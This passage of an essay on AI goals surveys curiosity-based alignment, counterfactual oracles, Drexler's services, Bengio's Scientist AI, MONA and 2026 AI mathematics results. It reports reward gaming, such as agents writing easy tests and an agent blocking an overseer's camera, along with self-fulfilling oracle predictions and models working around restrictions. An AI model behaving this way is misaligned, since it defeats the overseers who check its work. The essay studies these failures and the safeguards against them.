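The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can pursue intelligence for as long as it needs to and make paperclips later. The essay answers that this explains how such a system might behave for a while, but not whether its goal would survive a long competition. How much this matters depends on the size of the extra effort, which the essay doesn't estimate. If two systems grew equally fast except that one lost an extra 1% of its resources each time they doubled in size, it would take about 69 doublings before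 it was half as big as the other. By then both would have grown more than a hundred billion billion times, so a difference that small would seldom decide a competition.

A love of intelligence also has disadvantages, because a system that valued thinking for its own sake would sometimes think about things that didn't help it to compete. A system that valued thinking only as a means would not, so selection could favour either. One reader of the essay pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, and that a world where software can copy itself almost effortlessly might favour huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs.

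The essay regards lock-in as the strongest objection. A system with a trivial goal would not have to keep winning forever if it could gain enough power early on to end the competition. The essay replies that keeping control would still take a great deal of intelligence, since the system would have to watch for new threats and supervise its successors. This is true, but the system could value that intelligence only as a means of protecting its trivial goal.

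*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* describes evidence that would count against its argument, such as self-modifying systems usually keeping the goals they started with, or systems with narrow goals regularly beating systems that pursue intelligence for its own sake. Nobody has yet tested this with systems anywhere near superintelligence. Until someone does, the essay gives a reason to doubt that simple goals would last for ever, but not a strong reason to expect that knowledge or complexity would replace them.

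### Musk's plan for a maximally curious AI

Elon Musk proposed in 2023 that his new company, xAI, should make AI safe by making it "maximally curious". He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would protect people because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars". He preferred this to programming in a moral code, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

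Scott Alexander, who sympathised with the aim, criticised the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). His first objection was that being curious about something doesn't mean caring about it. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research usually harms the flies. A curious superintelligence might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity happy and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might scan everyone, study simulations of them instead, and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. Even if it found happy people fascinating, it would eventually learn all it wanted to know about them and turn to something else.

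This objection is strong because Musk's argument depends on much more than people being interesting. Leaving people alive, free and well would have to satisfy the system's curiosity better than any experiment or simulation, and this would have to remain true indefinitely. Combining curiosity with concern for people would help, but the two could still conflict. A robot that cared about a man trapped in a burning house might hesitate to rescue him if it was also curious about how people behave in fires.

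Alexander also doubted that developers could reliably give an AI the kind of curiosity they wanted. Suppose they reward a system whenever it acts curiously, and it uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to love discovery, or it may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could fully achieve by destroying the solar system and leaving nothing to know. If it judged how interesting things were by their complexity, it might eventually prefer random noise to people.

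Orseau's later agent avoids some of these outcomes because it doesn't count noise as knowledge and gains nothing from making the world easier to predict. But his proofs concern an ideal agent whose goal is specified exactly, and developers who train a neural network don't choose its goal so directly. Even a perfect version of Orseau's agent would have no reason to keep a person alive if it could learn more by dissecting them.

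Alexander thought it would be safer to build an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. An AI built with curiosity as its final goal might not obey. Alexander acknowledged that training an AI to follow orders reliably involves the same problem of knowing what it has really learned. But developers can at least practise on ordinary tasks, such as office work, before the system becomes powerful enough for a mistake to be disastrous.

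## Solving hard problems with systems that have no goals of their own

The order-following AI that Alexander preferred still pursues an order once it has one. Other researchers have proposed designs in which people keep the final goal and the AI supplies only answers, predictions, plans or single steps. All of these designs let a system work out sub-goals, but they differ in where the sub-goals are and in who or what acts on them.

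### Oracles that only answer

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "oracle" to mean a system that only answers questions. A research institute might ask an oracle how to treat a disease. The oracle would work out an answer, then wait for another question. If the answer is a research programme, its sub-goals are steps written in a document, which the oracle does not pursue. The scientists hold the final goal, since they decide whether to follow, change or discard the programme.

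An answer can still affect the world, because people act on it. Suppose the institute asks how many patients will join a trial and scores the oracle by comparing its answer with the actual number. If the oracle answers zero, the institute might cancel the trial, which would make the answer correct. An oracle trained on such scores could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions.

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a remedy in 2017, the counterfactual oracle. A simple version has four steps:

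1. The oracle writes its answer to a sealed file.
2. A random process decides whether anyone will read the file. Suppose it withholds the file one time in a hundred.
3. If it withholds the file, a program waits for the real outcome and scores the answer for accuracy.
4. If people read the file, the oracle gets a fixed score, whatever happens next.

The oracle's expected score is then 0.01 × (accuracy when nobody reads the answer) + 0.99 × (a constant). Influencing readers can't raise either term, so the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

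This works for a question about the number of patients in a trial, because the right answer becomes known even if nobody reads the file. It doesn't work for "What would cure this disease?", since nobody will test a treatment that nobody has read about. It also removes only the incentive that comes from the score. Training might still produce an oracle that cares about the accuracy of all its future answers, which would then have a reason to want more computers. Restricting a system to answering questions limits what it can do directly, but doesn't guarantee that it has no goals.

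### Drexler's services and divided roles

In 2019 Drexler proposed using a large collection of AI services instead of one general agent. Each service does a limited task, such as designing a molecule or checking a statistical analysis, with limited time and resources. Together the services could do anything a superintelligence could, including developing new services, but none of them would be in charge of the whole.

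In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler extends this to large projects with what he calls a structured agency architecture. It keeps four jobs apart:

1. Planning: models write several alternative plans. These are only documents, and nothing commits the models to carrying them out.
2. Choice: other models analyse the plans from different perspectives, and people choose one or ask for a revision.
3. Execution: separate systems carry out particular tasks. People limit each system's authority and resources, but not its intelligence.
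4. Assessment: monitoring systems observe the results and report back, so that people and models can revise the plan.

At the institute, a planning model might generate two plans, one to block a protein and one to repair a gene. The scientists choose the first, and an execution system with access to one laboratory and $50,000 tests 200 molecules. When an assessment model classifies all of them as toxic, the scientists ask for new plans. The chosen plan contains the sub-goals, each execution system receives one of them, and the scientists hold the final goal.

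Drexler points out that organisations already run large projects this way, and he thinks the method would work even for projects on the scale of a civilisation. But a whole system may want something even if none of its parts does. The institute's arrangement notices failures and tries new routes to a cure, so it wants a cure in the behaviourist sense. This objection is correct, but it weakens his case less than it might seem to, because the arrangement can't start on a new plan until people choose one. They can redirect it by choosing differently, much as Christiano's user can redirect a model with a new prompt.

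The protection depends on how well people choose. If one person has to make 1,000 decisions for a project in an eight-hour day, each gets less than 30 seconds. That person will probably start approving plans out of habit or ask a model to choose, and then people are no longer deciding in any useful sense.

Drexler worries less about AI agents that compete to survive than about systems that become very good at giving people what they appear to want, as social media algorithms do when they maximise engagement. This danger also applies to his own design, since planning models trained on which plans people choose may learn to write attractive plans rather than good ones. He accepts that his architecture leaves some kinds of failure unaddressed, and he has not yet worked out in detail how it would handle particular failures.

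### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers build a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but doesn't act. In June of that year he launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop it. The design has two main parts. One generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each is. The other answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

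Suppose the Scientist AI gives a 60% probability to the theory that a faulty gene causes the disease and 40% to the theory that a virus does. Someone proposes a treatment that has a 0.1% chance of seriously harming a patient if the first theory is right, and a 20% chance if the second is. The overall risk is

0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would have put the risk at 0.1%.

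The design also treats a piece of text as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a fact about the world. If a company announces that its drug works, the system's theories have to explain why the company would say so, and one explanation is that the company wants to sell the drug. Ordinary language models may copy people's goals from text, and this approach is meant to let the system learn about those goals without copying them.

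A Scientist AI could help the institute by predicting the results of possible experiments. The scientists would choose which to run, so the sub-goals of the research would be theirs. Bengio also proposes using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and block the action if that probability is too high.

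The limit on risk per action has to be very strict for long tasks. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 63%. To keep the total risk below 1%, the average risk per action has to be below about one in 100,000. Such small probabilities are hard to estimate reliably, especially for actions nobody has tried before.

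The case that a Scientist AI would have no goals is strongest for an ideal version that calculates every probability exactly. A real one would be a trained neural network that approximates those probabilities, and developers would have to check what else it had learned in training. It would also have to choose which theories to consider, because it couldn't consider them all. Choosing takes some planning, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue prediction does in general. But planning how to answer a question is a bounded task, and a system could do it without trying to influence anything except its own calculations.

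### Rewarding one step at a time

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a different approach for agents that take many steps, called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the total reward from all its steps, so it can learn to take early steps that earn reward only at the end. MONA scores each step separately, by its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be later. Later rewards don't affect a step's score, so the agent has no incentive to set them up.

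Suppose an agent first designs a test for new drugs and then looks for a drug that passes it. The agent has a 30% chance of success with a rigorous test and a 100% chance with an easy one. If the only reward is 1 for passing, ordinary training favours the easy test, which earns 1 on average instead of 0.3. Under MONA, an overseer might score the rigorous test 0.8 and the easy one 0.2, so the agent learns to design the rigorous test. It then looks for a drug that passes the test as a separate step.

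In a similar experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, but training with MONA did not. In another experiment, an agent received a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, but it was supposed to push in only one, and a camera would stop it when the first box went in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in others. The agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box.

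In MONA, the overseer supplies the foresight, so the long-term goal is in the overseer's judgement. The agent can still invent sub-goals and propose them, but it learns to pursue only those whose value the overseer recognises in advance. This makes the method safer but limits it, since an overseer may undervalue a preparatory step such as building an instrument. The overseer would score that step more accurately after seeing whether the instrument proved useful, but waiting would bring back the agent's incentive to manipulate later results.

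The critics suggested that a person could train an agent for long projects by rating each hour of its work. MONA is the only one of these designs that tests this directly, and its experiments support the suggestion on tasks of a few steps. They don't rule out long-term goals that an agent acquires in some other way, such as from human writing. An agent can still cheat within a single step if the overseer doesn't notice.

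### Loops, speed and choosing what to learn

The simplest objection to relying on tools is that a short program can turn one into an agent by running it in a loop, as scaffolding does with a language model. This would work even with a Scientist AI, if the program repeatedly asked it which action was most likely to produce a cure. A tool that is safe by itself can therefore still be made into an agent, so its developer has to control who can connect it to what. But the agent's goal comes from the question in the program, and anyone who can edit that question can change the goal. The objection shows that tools are easy to misuse, but not that they have goals of their own.

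Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will also outcompete tools, partly because they are faster. If an agent takes one minute per step and a person takes ten minutes to approve each step, approval makes the work take 11 times as long. That delay would be a serious disadvantage when defending a computer network against an attack, but it would hardly matter in a laboratory where each step is a week of growing cells, because ten minutes adds only about 0.1%.

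Gwern's other main reason is that an agent can choose what to learn. Suppose a drug becomes toxic to cells somewhere between 0 and 1,000 units, and a test reliably shows whether a given dose is toxic. A system that chooses the doses can start at 500 and halve the remaining range with every test, so it finds the threshold to within one unit in ten tests. A system that learns from random doses needs about 2,000 tests on average for the same precision.

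A tool can have this advantage too, if it recommends each dose and people carry out the test. But the same principle applies to much smaller choices, such as which data to study or which line of reasoning to continue. A person can't approve millions of these, so a competitive system has to make many choices by itself. But this doesn't mean people have to let it choose its experiments, spend money or decide which disease to work on.

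Both of Gwern's reasons concern what works best, so a tool could still be good enough for a particular problem. A more fundamental objection is that some problems may be too hard for any system without goals. Mathematics is the best test of this so far.

### The mathematical results of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a published result. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and in another 27% the model had solved special cases. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying many cases.

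The set-up was close to asking an oracle. OpenAI said it got most of the results by giving a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI chose the problems, but its announcement doesn't explain how. The model presumably chose most of the intermediate steps, since nobody suggested any after the first prompt. However, Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts suggested an approach.

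In one of the most important October results, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part is above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter for prime numbers have a real part of exactly 1/2, and until then nobody had ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width next to the edge of the region where they could lie. OpenAI said that this result didn't come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours' worth of computing.

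In September, OpenAI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a larger effort. The problem is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a smoothly moving fluid, as the Navier–Stokes equations describe it, can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI's staff launched agents on all the Millennium Prize problems that were still open and on a few other problems. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, according to a statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the effort used 10,000 agents.

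It is less certain who chose the approach. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, on related problems for almost a year. According to Willison, Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about their work had reached the company, and that its approach was similar to theirs. OpenAI told him that its model did not look up user data. If a prompt pointed the agents towards a promising approach, people supplied one of the most valuable sub-goals.

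In August, Claude had chosen its own approach to a related problem. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and checked one another's work. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros satisfy it, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

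Claude came up with hundreds of sub-goals, but some of its persistence came from Sumner, who mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks these messages helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. Claude also reached a different result from the one Sumner asked for. A system that strongly wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would presumably not have needed so much encouragement. The project is good evidence that a model can do original research without being very persistent, though one project can't show how common that is.

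Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length his statement describing how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right setting for trying this on the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. For example, the argument needed a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude suggested a length for the chain that Alpöge found astonishing. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, so the decisive work took about six weeks in total, though Claude may have worked for much shorter periods between Alpöge's contributions.

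Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that the AI could not have found the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. By his own account, Alpöge chose the most important early sub-goals, which supports Marcus's view of how this proof was found but is weaker evidence that such guidance is necessary. The October model solved many hard problems from a single prompt, and nobody has shown that a larger effort of the same kind would have failed on this one.

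These results count against the claim that hard questions require a system with goals of its own. People chose the problems, and each problem had a definite end. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved nothing like the takeover that Minsky imagined. But the results don't show that a system can answer such questions without planning. Inside each project, AI agents chose ideas, tested them and dropped those that failed. A system that looks like an oracle to the person asking the question may be an agent, or thousands of agents, while it works out the answer. If so, the useful distinction is between a system whose goal ends with the answer and one whose goal continues afterwards, but a correct proof doesn't reveal which kind of system produced it.

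### From proofs to laboratory work

A cure for a disease can take longer to check than a proof. Alpöge published his proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. It was 17 million lines long, yet independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it was valid, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. No program can verify a cure, so the institute has to treat patients and wait, perhaps for years, to find out whether they stay well.

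Failed attempts also take much longer in a laboratory. Claude could try 650 ideas that didn't work and start again. If each idea had needed a month of experiments, one after another, the first attempt would have taken 54 years. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", while Williams suggests that the necessary kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Medical research falls in between, because its results are testable but most of the tests are slow and expensive. A system would have to rely more on judgement about which experiments to try, and it would get far less feedback to help it develop that judgement.

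People need to understand medical research plans to choose between them safely, whereas they can accept a proof they don't understand if they trust the program that checked it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for the October results but expected mathematicians who understood the new ideas to find some. He noted that people could also leave it to AI models to understand and apply the new ideas. In Drexler's architecture, that would take away much of people's ability to choose, even if they still had to approve every plan.

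Mathematics also provides almost no evidence about how a persistent system would treat people who obstruct it, since people hardly ever obstruct work on a proof, whereas they would often obstruct a medical agent. Recent models have sometimes worked around restrictions during much shorter tasks.

The institute could still try to split a five-year project into about 250 week-long tasks. After each task, the scientists would read the results and choose the next one. No single system would need to pursue a cure for five years, because the scientists would keep that goal between tasks. But each system might return something slightly different from what the scientists asked for, as Claude did in August. In that case the difference was obvious and the result was valuable. Over 250 tasks, small differences could turn a search for a cure into a search for something easier to measure, such as a lower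 blood marker, and the scientists would have to notice this from the systems' reports.
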